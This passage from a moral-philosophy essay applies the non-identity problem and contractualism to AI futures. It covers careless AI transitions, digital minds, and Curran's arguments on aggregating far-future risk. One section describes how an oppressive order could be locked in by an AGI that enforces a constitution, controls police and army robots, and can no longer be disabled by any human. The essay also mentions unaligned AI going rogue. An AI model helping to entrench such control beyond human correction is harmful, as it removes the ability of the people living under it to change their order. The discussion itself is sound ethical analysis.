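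Suppose instead that she permits creating both. Then she allows Bobby's welfare to fall from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life. Critics often accuse total utilitarians of making particular people worse off to have more people, but even a total utilitarian would refuse here, because total welfare is 100 with Bobby alone and 20 with both. The narrow theorist might say that Bobby has no standing to object, since we could also have created Amy alone, and then he would not have existed. Thornley finds this unconvincing because Bobby does exist if we create both, and we could have made him much better off. The verdict would look even worse if Bobby's welfare would have been 1,000 had we created him alone.

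The remaining answer is that the only permissible option is to create Bobby alone. This seems the most natural answer for a complaint theorist, because every other option gives someone a complaint. But it means that adding an impermissible option has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

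The narrow theorist can say that the new option matters because it gives Amy a complaint. Complaints are comparisons with the alternatives, so we should expect a theory based on them to depend on what the alternatives are. This is the best of the three positions, but Thornley has a good reply. Amy's complaint rules out the only one of the original two options in which she would have existed, so she never lives at all, which is no better for her. (Joe Horton calls this the problem of backfiring complaints.) The theorist could say instead that we must create Bobby for his own sake, or because that is the best outcome. But the same reason would have applied when the only choice was between Amy and Bobby, so the theorist would have to give up the narrow view.

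### When an AI developer has the third option

Thornley's third option hardly ever arises for human populations two centuries from now. A future that contained both A and B would have to include every conception from two different histories. Even a small change to the careless transition, such as setting money aside for its eventual victims, would probably cause different people to be born. A narrow theorist can therefore avoid the problem in practice, but only because almost nothing we do now could give people that far in the future an ordinary complaint against us.

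If digital minds ever exist, they would make this a practical question. Suppose a developer has stored the starting states of two sets of digital minds, with a million in each set. In a rushed launch, the developer would run set A at welfare 1, and in a careful launch, it would run set B at welfare 100. It could also divide its computers between the two sets and run both at welfare 10.

If the rushed launch is permissible, the developer may give the minds in A lives barely worth living when running both sets would have made them ten times better off and created a million more good lives. If running both is permissible, the developer may cut the welfare of every mind in B by 90 points to make room for A. If only the careful launch is permissible, the rushed launch is wrong because the developer could have run both sets, which it also must not do. A developer that wanted to rush could then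 sign a contract that limited it to running one set at a time. Without the option of running both, the minds in A would have no complaint about a welfare of 1, and on a narrow view the rushed launch would be permissible again.

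## Victims of a locked-in or oppressive future

When a careless AI transition leaves people poor two centuries later, the ministers who rushed it are long dead and nobody alive is choosing to keep those people poor. In an oppressive order, the censors who read people's messages and the guards who lock them in are alive and could stop. A theorist therefore has more grounds for calling the order's subjects victims, even though those born long after its founding may owe their existence to it.

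### What lock-in means

The standard discussion is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) They count a feature of society as locked in from a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) recommends this definition over one that requires a state nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry MacAskill most, the people in power could change things but never do. This matters for complaints because rulers who could free their subjects and don't are choosing to keep them unfree.

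The essay describes how a political order could become permanent. Whoever dominates the world after AGI arrives trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it control of the police and army robots, and stores copies of it in several places. The rulers periodically reload the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. Leaders could reach this point in stages, securing ten years in power, using those years to secure twenty more, and using the twenty to secure forty, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rule with far fewer supporters.

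*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous systems may break the law and undermine the regime, while automation leaves many citizens redundant and disaffected. That may well be right over centuries, but even an order that lasts only sixty years will, by its end, rule mostly over people conceived after its founding. Such an order may not need very advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) traces AI-enabled repression to features such as overreliance on automation, centralized data and gaps in oversight, which occur in democracies as well as autocracies and do not depend on highly accurate systems.

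### Trying objections on Sarah

Suppose that each year of life under an oppressive order contains 0.5 points of happiness and 0.2 points of suffering, and that each year in a free state contains 0.8 and 0.1. Mina is born in year 50 of the order and lives under it for eighty years. If the founders had set up a free state instead, Theo would have been born that year, and Mina would never have existed. The order also contains political prisoners and a class of subjects whom the rulers designed to be content. The Forethought essay suggests that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse its leader for this reason.

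| | Happiness | Suffering | Lifetime welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mina, an ordinary subject | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| A political prisoner | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| A placid subject | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Theo, in the free state | 64 | 8 | 56 |

Many philosophers think Mina can object to the founding even though it was not worse for her, because an act can harm a person, violate her rights or show her disrespect without leaving her worse off overall. Parfit thinks no claim of this kind solves the non-identity problem, because Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong.

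This argument works only if Sarah did nothing wrong. Parfit grants that if her child had faced a much greater disadvantage, so that it was doubtful whether its life was worth living, we might plausibly have appealed to the child's rights or to the harm done to it. We can therefore test an objection made on Mina's behalf by imagining a founder in Sarah's position, such as a company that can either populate an empty planet with people who will live in a police state or leave the planet empty. If we would condemn the police state even then, the wrong lies in what the company does to the settlers.

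The prisoner's objection passes easily, because it assumes only that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it. His life is worth −20, and a company that could populate the planet only with people like him ought to leave it empty. But the objection doesn't help Mina. Every large population will also contain some miserable people, so the objection counts to some degree against humanity's survival in any form. If one subject in twenty is a prisoner of this kind, and one citizen in a thousand of the free state has an equally bad life through illness, then in populations of ten billion, 500 million subjects and 10 million citizens have such lives. Someone who adds complaints together will strongly prefer the free state. A contractualist who compares only the strongest complaints will find equally strong ones on both sides, and will prefer neither state unless he lets numbers break the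 tie or gives extra weight to misery that other people inflict.

### Suffering inside a good life

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that Mina's suffering counts against creating her even though her life is worth living. He uses a distinction Mogensen borrowed from Gert, between reasons that can require an act and reasons that can only permit it. Mogensen applied it to whole lives, but Pummer applies it separately to the good and bad parts of a life. The suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it. The happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it, which can make creating the person acceptable despite the suffering. An act is wrong if the balance of requiring reasons favours some alternative and the permitting reasons for the act over that alternative are too weak.

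In Pummer's main example, Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. If the only alternative is to create nobody, her happiness justifies creating her. But suppose we could create Bobby instead, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness then gives us no permitting reason to create her rather than him, because he would have just as much. So nothing justifies her six months of suffering, and creating her is wrong.

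The founders of Mina's order are in a similar position. Mina would suffer 16 points to Theo's 8, so the founders have a requiring reason to choose the free state. She would also be less happy than Theo, so they have no permitting reason to choose the order, leaving aside whatever they themselves gain. Pummer avoids Parfit's objection because he takes the alternative into account. Sarah can justify her child's suffering by its happiness, but a woman who could have had a happier child who suffered less cannot.

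Pummer does not decide whether the founders wrong Mina. She has a partial complaint about her suffering but no overall complaint about existing. If a partial complaint isn't enough for someone to count as wronged, he says, we should reject the idea that every wrong act wrongs someone. His view would then imply that the founders act wrongly, but it would no longer require wrongs to have victims.

Pummer's reasoning applies more easily to oppression than to Clare's case. A child who lives to eighty will usually suffer more than one who dies at forty, because she lives longer. At the rates for a free state, Clare's first child would have 32 points of happiness and 4 of suffering, and her second would have 64 and 8. So the requiring reasons favour the shorter life. To avoid this result, Pummer adds the principle that a person's happiness can partly silence, or weaken, the reason her suffering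 provides. Here the second child's extra 32 points of happiness would have to silence more than 4 of her 8 points of suffering. He leaves open exactly how silencing works. Mina's case doesn't need this principle, because she has both more suffering and less happiness than Theo.

The placid subject is harder for Pummer. Her life contains no suffering, so on his view there is no requiring reason against creating her. He accepts that we may create a less happy person instead of a happier one when neither would suffer. He suspects that people who disagree have not properly imagined a life without even boredom, and he describes a woman alone on a distant planet who is perfectly content with food, scenery and mathematics. The example makes his verdict easier to accept for her, but the verdict is less convincing for someone whose rulers have made her content so that she will never rebel.

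A larger population could also strengthen the founders' case. Twenty billion people like Mina would have 800 billion points of happiness in total, compared with 640 billion for ten billion people like Theo. That gives the founders a permitting reason to choose the order. Pummer thinks such reasons grow stronger as the number of happy people rises, but he doesn't say by how much, so it is unclear whether the founders could excuse oppression by planning for enough subjects.

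### Harm without comparison

Curran's test for a complaint, like most statements of the non-identity problem, compares how someone fares with how she would otherwise have fared. Seana Shiffrin argues that harm does not always depend on this comparison. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, the blow harms you even if the gold leaves you better off overall. Elizabeth Harman goes further and holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an act harms a person if it causes her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, whether or not she is worse off as a result. On Harman's account, the founders harm Mina because the order they created causes her to suffer.

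Parfit's argument is awkward for Harman, because Sarah's child will die at forty and death is on the list of harms. Every child will feel pain and eventually die, so if parents cause these harms by having children, harm alone can't make an act wrong. A defender of Harman could say that harm needs a justification. Sarah has one because her child's life is good, but Clare doesn't, because she could have given another child the same benefits with less harm. This is close to the position of Pummer, who objects that Harman recognises only requiring reasons. To explain why people may have happy children who will suffer a little, Harman would have to say that happiness can require us to create people, which would mean giving up the procreation asymmetry.

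Other critics doubt that this sort of harm matters morally. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to repair his heart differs morally from someone who opens it for no purpose, but a list of the bad states they cause does not distinguish them. The founders might compare themselves to the surgeon, since Mina's suffering comes with a life worth living, but the surgeon saves the patient from something worse. If the founders had never created Mina, nothing bad would have happened to her. Her happiness is therefore more like the gold bar, a benefit she would not have suffered without. It may compensate her, but the founders cannot claim to have rescued her.

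Harm is also more plausible here than in Clare's case. Matthew Hanser argues that choosing to create someone who will face a hardship is not always the same as causing the hardship. Clare arguably does not cause her child's disease, since she only conceives a child who will have it, but the founders of a police state do cause its arrests, because they set up the state to make them.

### A threshold for an acceptable life

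Another proposal is that creating a child below some acceptable level of welfare harms or wrongs her, even if her life is worth living. Eduardo Rivera-López sets the level at a normal quality of life, and Lukas Meyer holds that future people will have claims against us that we can define by what is enough for them. Bonnie Steinbock describes a decent minimum that includes being able to enjoy things, learn and have relationships. If the threshold were 35, Mina would fall 11 points short and the placid subject 5, so this proposal covers the contented victims whom Pummer leaves out.

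A threshold can't distinguish Sarah's choice from Clare's. If each year of life is worth one point, Sarah's child and Clare's first child both have 40, so both women act wrongly if the threshold is 50 and neither does if it is 35. The proposal therefore doesn't explain why Clare should wait, or what is wrong with bringing about a future at 40 points when we could have had one at 80. A threshold of 35 does imply that the company that creates a police state on an empty planet acts wrongly and that Sarah does not, which is enough for a theorist who mainly wants to explain what is wrong with tyranny.

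Pummer gives a good counterexample. You want a slice of watermelon, but opening the fridge would somehow create an adult in a remote place who lives for one pleasant day and dies peacefully watching the sunset. Her life is far below any sensible threshold, so opening the fridge seems wrong, which Pummer finds hard to believe.

Setting the level is also difficult. If an oppressive order covers the whole world for centuries, a life like Mina's becomes normal, so founders judged by a normal quality of life could meet the standard by lowering what counts as normal. A fixed minimum avoids this, but the rulers could then meet the standard by keeping everyone just above it.

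### Rights and exploitation

Mina could also complain that the founders violated her rights, as the airline agent violated Smith's. Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a $50,000 contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and give it to him at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would never have existed. Philosophers who follow James Woodward can say that the couple violates the child's right not to be a slave. Mina would have rights against censorship and arbitrary arrest, and so would the placid subjects, however content they are.

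Suppose the couple in Kavka's example had needed the $50,000 for fertility treatment and could not have had a child in any other way. Like Sarah, they would be choosing between this child and no child. Few people would think the sale less outrageous. Parfit's comparison therefore doesn't count against rights in this case, since the sale is wrong even when the couple could not have had a different child. This is the main reason victim-based theories condemn oppression more firmly than a future that is merely poor.

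Parfit raises another objection in *Reasons and Persons*. If a person is glad to be alive and doesn't regret what brought her into existence, we can perhaps treat her as having waived the right, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would consent to heart surgery. David Velleman replies that a child does not give up her birthright by being glad she was born. His reply is even stronger for the placid subjects, since their rulers designed them to be glad.

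Appealing to rights may also imply that too many people act wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose children are certain to be slaves. If it's wrong to create a child whose right to freedom others will violate, this couple acts wrongly by having one, which seems harsh, and so did Mina's parents. Hallie Liberto's account avoids this by appealing to exploitation, since the couple who sell their child profit unfairly at the child's expense and the enslaved couple do not. Founders who live off their subjects' labour exploit them in this sense, but a fanatic who sacrifices a great deal to set up a police state may not.

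It may be simpler to describe this as a right not to be enslaved by anyone. The slaveholder enslaves the couple's child, and the couple do not. Mina's parents do not oppress her either. Ingmar Persson worries that a child's rights may conflict with her parents' right to have children as they choose, but no such conflict arises with the founders of a police state, because nobody has a right to found one.

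### Founding an order and keeping it going

Mina may not need to show that the founders wronged her. On Curran's test she has no complaint against them, because they could not have given her a better life. But in year 60, when she is ten, whoever rules could free everyone. She would then have ten years worth 0.3 points each and seventy worth 0.7, for a total of 52 instead of 24. If the rulers do not free everyone, she has an ordinary complaint of 28 against them, because she already exists whatever they decide.

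| Decision | Mina's welfare if the decision had gone the other way | Her complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founding the order, year 0 | — | None |
| Refusing to free people, year 50, just before her birth | 56 | 32 |
| Refusing in year 60 | 52 | 28 |
| Refusing in year 90 | 40 | 16 |
| Refusing in year 120 | 28 | 4 |

These complaints overlap, so they should not be added together. But the one from year 50 covers the whole difference between her life and an equally long life in freedom. The non-identity problem therefore prevents her from blaming the founders, but the rest of her complaint stands as long as someone could have freed her. The rulers of year 60 treat her as badly as the founders treated a child who was ten in year 0, since both lose 28 points.

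People born later under the order can't object to the rulers' refusal to free everyone in year 60, because freeing everyone would have changed who was born afterwards. But they can object to refusals made after they were conceived, so each generation of rulers has its own victims. On the account of lock-in escape velocity, each generation will also have decisions to make, because someone must extend the order at each stage.

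Suppose the rulers say every year that they will decide next year. Mina loses only 0.4 points from each delay, so her complaint against any one delay looks weak. A contractualist can reply that he judges principles rather than single acts, and that under a principle allowing rulers to delay for as long as they like, she loses 28 points from year 60 onwards.

The rulers' own complaints present a more serious difficulty. If a dictator would fall from 100 to 56 by giving up power, he loses 44, so on welfare alone his complaint against freeing everyone is stronger than Mina's complaint against remaining oppressed. Contractualists do not add complaints together, so the number of subjects doesn't change this. They can reply that nobody can reasonably object to losing benefits he was never entitled to, but this reply depends on a view about rights or fairness. A theorist who counts only gains and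 losses in welfare therefore has trouble condemning even the rulers who are oppressing Mina.

Philosophers have made similar arguments about reparations for slavery. Slavery changed who was born, so the present-day descendants of slaves would probably not exist without it, and Andrew Cohen asks how anyone can claim compensation for a wrong that was a condition of her existence. George Sher answers by pointing to later wrongs, each of which harmed people who already existed. Former slaves had a claim to compensation, and people who refused to pay it also harmed the children those former slaves already had. Those children then had claims of their own, and failing to meet them harmed the next generation.

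If half of what a parent should have received would have reached her child, a claim of 28 becomes 14 for the child and 7 for the grandchild, ignoring interest. Claims against a continuing order need not shrink this way, because each subject has been deprived of her own freedom. They would begin to shrink only after the subjects are freed. If the rulers free Mina in year 60, she has still lost 4 points because of their delay, but any child she conceives afterwards can claim only for the part of her unpaid compensation that would have reached the child.

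Looking at continuing wrongs also helps when a political order has no clear beginning. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Thousands of officials and companies might each buy a system or skip a safeguard, and none of them would have founded the resulting order. If a small group holds power in year 60, Mina can still complain that its members do not give it up.

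### When nobody can switch it off

Now suppose the constitutional AGI works as its designers intended, and that by year 60 no human can change or disable it. This might happen without a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two countries that put their automated armies under a treaty that would remain in force even if both came to regret it. Everyone alive in year 60 might want to free Mina and be unable to.

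Mina could still blame the founders for leaving out an exit. In Parfit's example of the broken glass, the wrong is leaving the glass in the wood, even though the child steps on it a century later. Suppose the founders could have added a secret instruction to end the order in year 60. Nobody would have known about it, so life until then would have been almost the same. In the fast version of the rough model of how altered conceptions spread, one altered conception leads to about 700,000 altered people after fifty years, fewer than one in ten thousand of today's population. So Mina would almost certainly have been born anyway, and she has a complaint of 28 against the founders. However, the model's rate of spread is invented. Even if it is right, someone born in year 100 could not make the same complaint, because by then practically everyone would be a different person.

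People might also be able to do more than they think, because even an automated order may depend on them to run power stations, make chips or repair robots. They could perhaps stop it together even if none of them could alone. If so, Mina has a complaint against them as a group, although each worker can truthfully say that her own refusal would have changed nothing.

Mina might also have a complaint against the AGI itself. A system that can interpret a constitution and decide disputes might understand what it is doing to her, and a human official with that understanding could not excuse himself by saying he was enforcing the law. But the official could have refused. If training has left the system unable to act differently, it has no option under which Mina would fare better, so she has no complaint against it on Curran's test. If it could act differently, the order is less secure than its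 founders thought. It is also disputed whether a machine can wrong anybody.

The remaining answer is that nobody wrongs Mina in year 60, just as nobody wrongs the victims of an earthquake. On a strict complaint theory, this has the perverse result that the founders can avoid giving later subjects any complaint by making the oppression impossible to end. If the founders let a council vote on the order every ten years, their successors wrong Mina each time they vote to keep it, whereas nobody wrongs her if the founders destroy the only key. This works against everyone whose existence depends on the founding, but not against people already alive, who can object to the destruction of the key.

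A theorist who finds this unacceptable has to say that the founders wronged Mina fifty years before she was born, and an appeal to rights seems the best way to do so. Rights protect the placid subjects as well as Mina, and they do not depend on whether anybody could have given her a better life. Most people would say that someone who plants a bomb with a hundred-year timer violates the rights of whoever it kills, so the founders could apparently violate Mina's rights before she existed. If planting the bomb also delayed the bus of a victim's great-grandparents, and the victim would never have lived without that delay, it is still hard to believe that the bomber is innocent. Boonin would say that the delay does matter, for that reason.

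## Contractualism and the standpoint of whoever will live later

The founders of an oppressive order know that somebody will live under it but not that Mina will, much as the bomber knows that his bomb will kill somebody but not whom. Some contractualists think this knowledge is enough to give Mina a complaint against the founders, even though she owes her existence to them. In their view, the objection to an order comes from a standpoint, such as that of a person living under it, and whoever is born into that position can make the objection.

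### Kumar on putting later people at risk

Contractualists already use standpoints when they discuss people who are alive. A driver cannot find out what every pedestrian wants, so Scanlon judges principles by "generic reasons", the reasons that people in a certain position typically have. Kumar applies this method to people who do not exist yet in *Risking Future Generations* (2018). He first did so in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), which argues that a mother who neglects her duty to protect her child from serious harm fails to respect whichever child she then has.

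The later article starts from risk. Suppose you are teaching your daughter to ride a bicycle when a driver speeds past. He hits nobody, but Kumar thinks he has wronged you both by putting you in danger without good reason.

It is less obvious who is at risk when the people do not exist yet. Kumar imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar thinks this child was still at risk, even though it carries none of the dangerous mutations, because a risk depends on the evidence people have when they choose and on the class of people the evidence is about. A man's risk of going bald by fifty, for example, is the proportion of men like him who do. In the same way, a policy can put "people who will live two centuries from now" at risk, although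 nobody can say who they will be and the policy helps to determine who they are.

Apply this to the careless AI transition, which leaves people two centuries later with lives worth 20 instead of 80, while each living person gains 3 points. From the standpoint of a person living two centuries later, carelessness costs 60 points. The strongest objection to the careful transition is the 3 points that each living person loses, so a contractualist who takes up standpoints must reject the careless one. (Kumar would describe the objection a little differently. He holds that people in that position have a reason not to be poor, whatever the alternative, and that we compare only when we ask whether another principle would burden anyone as heavily.)

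His conclusion holds even if the harm never happens. If a company installs a control system that has a one in ten chance of failing disastrously in 200 years, and the system happens not to fail, the company has still wronged the people alive then, as the speeding driver wrongs the cyclist.

Parfit argued that someone who is glad to exist would waive any right that her creation violated. Kumar replies that whether others have wronged her does not depend on how she feels about it. Mina may be unable to regret the founding wholeheartedly, because she would not exist without it, but she can still blame the founders for how little they cared about whoever would live there. He concedes that this blame is less personal than usual.

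Kumar wants to show that such policies wrong later people, not merely that the policies are wrong. This matters because we normally think that what we owe to other people takes priority over our other reasons. If living workers have claims on us, and our duty to later generations is only impersonal, then putting today's jobs ahead of the climate, or of a safe AI transition, starts to look reasonable.

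### The original position

John Rawls offers another way to ignore which particular people will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits him with the first systematic account, within a theory of justice, of what we owe to future people. Rawls asks which principles people would choose in an "original position", an imagined meeting where nobody knows who in society she will be. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman used this device against the non-identity problem. He argued that the parties care how well they will live, not which particular person they will be. A party who knows that she will live two centuries after the AI transition, but not in which population, would choose the careful transition because a life at 80 is better than a life at 20, and it makes no difference to her that the two lives would belong to different people.

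The outcome of the meeting depends on who attends because, as Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *Contractualism and Future Generations*, only the beliefs of those included in the relevant "we" will count. If the meeting includes only people who will exist whatever anyone decides, practically nobody who will live two centuries from now attends. If it includes everyone who could possibly exist, nearly all the parties will never live, and they might bargain for a huge population to improve their chances. Reiman's argument works best if each party knows that she will live but nothing else about herself. But such a party has no reason to worry about extinction, except as something that might kill her.

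Finneron-Burns defends a view close to Kumar's, first in a 2016 article and then in her 2024 book *What We Owe to Future People*. She argues that even if existing is good for a person, this good does not automatically outweigh the burdens that come with it, so someone in Mina's position could reasonably reject the principle that led to her creation. She and Kumar also agree that an interest in existing is not among the interests that make up a standpoint.

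### An empty future

That exclusion has a large effect on AI outcomes. Suppose living people could also choose to stop having children, and machines would look after the last generation so well that each living person would lose only 1 point.

| | Each living person | A person two centuries later | Strongest complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful transition | 72 | 80 | 3 |
| Careless transition | 75 | 20 | 60 |
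| No more children | 74 | — | 1 |

A person living two centuries later would have a powerful objection to the degraded future, but in the empty future no such person exists to object. A contractualist who minimises the strongest complaint would even prefer the childless ending to the careful transition, because it spares each living person a loss of 2 points.

The limit has a reasonable basis. An employer must provide safe conditions for whoever fills a job, even if she doesn't know who that will be. If she abolishes the job, nobody can object that its conditions would have been unsafe. Kumar similarly counts a standpoint only if it describes the interests of someone who exists, has existed, or who we have reason to believe will exist. A contractualist who dropped this condition and added an interest in existing would have to consider a complaint from everyone we fail to create.

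Still, the limit has some odd consequences. In a footnote, Kumar considers what to say if it turns out that nobody lives in the further future. He thinks the risky policy was still wrong, although it wronged no one. So on his view an act can be wrong without a victim, provided that the agent had reason to expect one. Suppose a comet destroys humanity in 2100. The company that installed the dangerous control system in 2030 acted wrongly, since it expected people to depend on the system in 2230. But if the company had been planning all along to end humanity by then, it would have had no reason to expect anyone to depend on the system, and this objection to installing it would disappear. (People alive in 2100 could object to the killing, of course.)

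Contractualism also has trouble with uncertain extinction. Suppose the careless transition has an even chance of ending humanity before 2230 and otherwise leaves people at 20. If we discount the later people's complaint by the chance that anyone will exist to make it, it falls from 60 to 30, and the danger of extinction makes the transition easier to justify to them. If we consider only the people who will live, all of whom would have 20, the complaint stays at 60 and the danger makes no difference to it. Kumar's definition of risk suggests the second approach. Either way, the chance of extinction counts against the transition only because of the people it would kill.

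The limit follows from the purpose of standpoints, which is to represent people who will live. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad for some further reason needs to base that reason on something other than these standpoints.

### Whether the standpoint belongs to anyone

The main objection to this approach is that a standpoint is not a person. On one of the two readings that *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) distinguishes, the type "future person" has the reason to object. But reasons belong to particular people, and contractualism is about what we owe to each other, so a theory of what we owe to types would be a different theory. If an employee turned out to have quite different interests from those we ascribe to employees in general, we should surely consider her actual interests.

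Alternatively, the reason could be Mina's own and consist in how people of her type fare. Martin argues that this conflicts with the rule that people may object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's example, someone who wants to stop a theme park from destroying the Grand Canyon can object that she would lose the chance to enjoy it, but cannot appeal to the canyon's own value. If Mina objects that Theo would have had a better life, she too seems to appeal to something other than what happens to her. This would bring back the impersonal reasons that the standpoint was supposed to replace.

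Kumar answers that all contractualist entitlements are general. A pedestrian has a claim against a drunk driver simply because she is a pedestrian. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, similarly argue that the reasons people have against one another reflect each person's moral significance regardless of outcomes. Scanlon has said that the relevant objections are those any individual would have because they are in a certain position. He finds it unclear whether people in non-identity cases lack such an objection, though he says he has no worked-out view.

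The pedestrian, however, also has the reason in her own right, since the driver could have hit her. Martin illustrates the difference with a choice between two treatment programmes for a painful disease. The better one, A, and the cheaper one, B, suit patients with different medical characteristics, so no patient could benefit from both. A patient whom only B can help does not want us to choose A, and it would be perverse to object to B on her behalf because "patients" would fare better under A. If we don't know which programme would suit her, we can fairly describe her simply as a patient, because for all we know she might end up in either programme. But each person living two centuries from now could belong to only one future, the careless or the careful.

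The same reasoning seems to give children born soon after a decision a partial complaint. Suppose the share of conceptions that a decision leaves unaffected halves every ten years, the slower of the two invented rates used earlier. A child born ten years later then has an even chance of being someone who would have existed anyway. For all anyone knows, she could have lived in the better future, so she has about half an ordinary complaint. After two centuries the chance is about one in a million, and a loss of 60 points gives a complaint of about 0.00006.

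Martin's argument is strong against comparisons such as 60 with 3, but weaker against Mina's case. Martin wants a description narrow enough to match the actual person's reasons. Someone who would exist only if the transition were careless has no better alternative to point to, and neither does someone who would exist only if the founders set up a police state. But the second person can still object to censorship and arbitrary arrest, because that objection never relied on a comparison. Martin mostly leaves such objections aside, suggesting that they deserve a closer look, and examines their limits in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* (2024).

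A related criticism is that appealing to standpoints can show that an act is wrong but not that it wrongs anyone. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, discusses Boonin's Wilma, who skips her pills and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. Wilma wrongs Pebbles only if she could not justify the act to Pebbles herself. Pebbles loves her life, which she has only because of her mother's carelessness, and she might reasonably think that this justifies what Wilma did. Rivka Weinberg replies that Pebbles should not credit Wilma with her existence, since never existing would have been no loss to her. Katz finds it arbitrary to blame Wilma for the blindness while giving her no credit for the music and friendships in Pebbles's life, because the same act produced them all. Finneron-Burns thinks Pebbles could reasonably judge the act justified or unjustified, but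 Katz points out that this leaves it unclear whether Wilma has wronged her.

If he is right, ministers who choose the careless transition act wrongly, and anyone may condemn them for it. The people who live badly two centuries later would have no special standing to resent the ministers or demand compensation. Kumar also could not say that what we owe these people has the same priority as what we owe our neighbours.

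### Full complaints that are still weak

Curran grants for the sake of argument that these objections fail and that future people have complaints as good as anyone else's. She then tries to show that most attempts to help people in the far future would still lose out to helping someone now. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment has a 99.999 per cent chance of curing him. There is enough money for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not both. The pills would save 5,000 lives on average.

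Contractualists have two ways to measure complaints when the results are uncertain. On the ex ante view, a person's complaint is the change in her own prospects. On the ex post view, we consider the people who would end up harmed, whoever they are, and discount each complaint according to how much the choice changes the chance of that harm. Suppose that everyone would lose 40 points by dying:

| | Ex ante complaints | Ex post complaints |
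| --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur | One of almost 40 | One of almost 40 |
| The group, if each person's risk is independent | 100 million of 0.002 | About 5,000 of 40 |
| The group, if all share one fate | 100 million of 0.002 | 100 million of 0.002 |

On the ex ante view, Arthur's complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so he gets the treatment. On the ex post view, it matters whether the risks are independent. If they are, almost certainly between 4,700 and 5,300 people will die without the pills. The group then has about 5,000 complaints as strong as Arthur's, and since contractualists use numbers to break ties, the group gets the pills.

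If all 100 million share one fate, there is a one in 20,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's complaint then shrinks to 0.002, so Arthur wins again. Curran thinks the main risks that worry people who want to protect the far future have this structure, including unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), which either goes rogue or doesn't. The size of the group makes no difference, so Arthur would also win against ten billion people.

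Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a version about AI. A philanthropist can save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but has a 99.99995 per cent chance of saving nobody. The 100 million are alive today, so something other than living in the future must explain why their complaints are weak.

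Some theorists let weaker complaints add up when they are close enough in strength to the stronger ones they compete with. Curran argues that this does not help. Suppose Harry must run a tiny risk of being killed by a car to reach a child choking across the road. It would be wrong for him to stay put, which suggests that a tiny risk of death is not close enough to near-certain death to compete with it. One might decide whether complaints are close enough in strength before discounting them, so that the 100 million complaints of death could add up. Curran replies that airlines could then never shorten journeys by flying over a remote island with one inhabitant, because there is always a minute chance that a plane will fall on him.

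Another objection is that many real risks are much higher than one in a million. Curran answers that complaints depend on how far we can reduce the risk, and that we rarely control the far future well enough to reduce it by much. This is plausible for one donor's gift, but less so for some decisions about AI. The ten-year pause considered earlier cut the risk from 20 to 7 per cent, which would be worth 5.2 points to someone who stands to lose 40. That person's complaint would be 2,600 times as strong as the complaint of someone in the group competing with Arthur. It is still weaker than Arthur's own complaint, but a pause need not take money from his treatment.

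Her argument also weakens the complaints that can be made from the standpoint of later people. If a careful transition would certainly raise their welfare from 20 to 80, their complaint against carelessness is 60. If it would only make the bad future less likely, their complaint is 60 multiplied by the reduction in risk. The reduction must be more than 5 percentage points for this to exceed the 3 points that each living person would lose, however many people would live in that future.

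### The volcano

The argument may have implausible implications. Curran considers a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing everyone. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead save Donald, who is dying in another city. Since the citizens would all live or die together, contractualism favours Donald on both views. Most people think that governments should protect cities from volcanoes, and Curran admits that the conclusion is hard to accept.

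One of her replies is to judge whole programmes of protection. A single project has a one in 2,000 chance of saving its city, but a government that protected 2,400 such cities, each with its own volcano, would have about a 70 per cent chance of saving at least one. With 9,200 cities, the chance would be 99 per cent. On the ex post view, the people saved would then have complaints almost as strong as Donald's. Curran thinks that a similar programme against long-term catastrophes would need impractically many projects. Such a programme may be impossible in principle against a single catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent. If that is right, no programme against it could have more than a one in a thousand chance of saving anyone.

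She admits two problems with this reply. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint of 40 discounted by 30 per cent is only 28, which is weaker than Donald's. Letting nearly equal complaints add up would fix this. The reply would also justify useless projects, since a government could attach one to a successful programme and the programme as a whole would still save lives.

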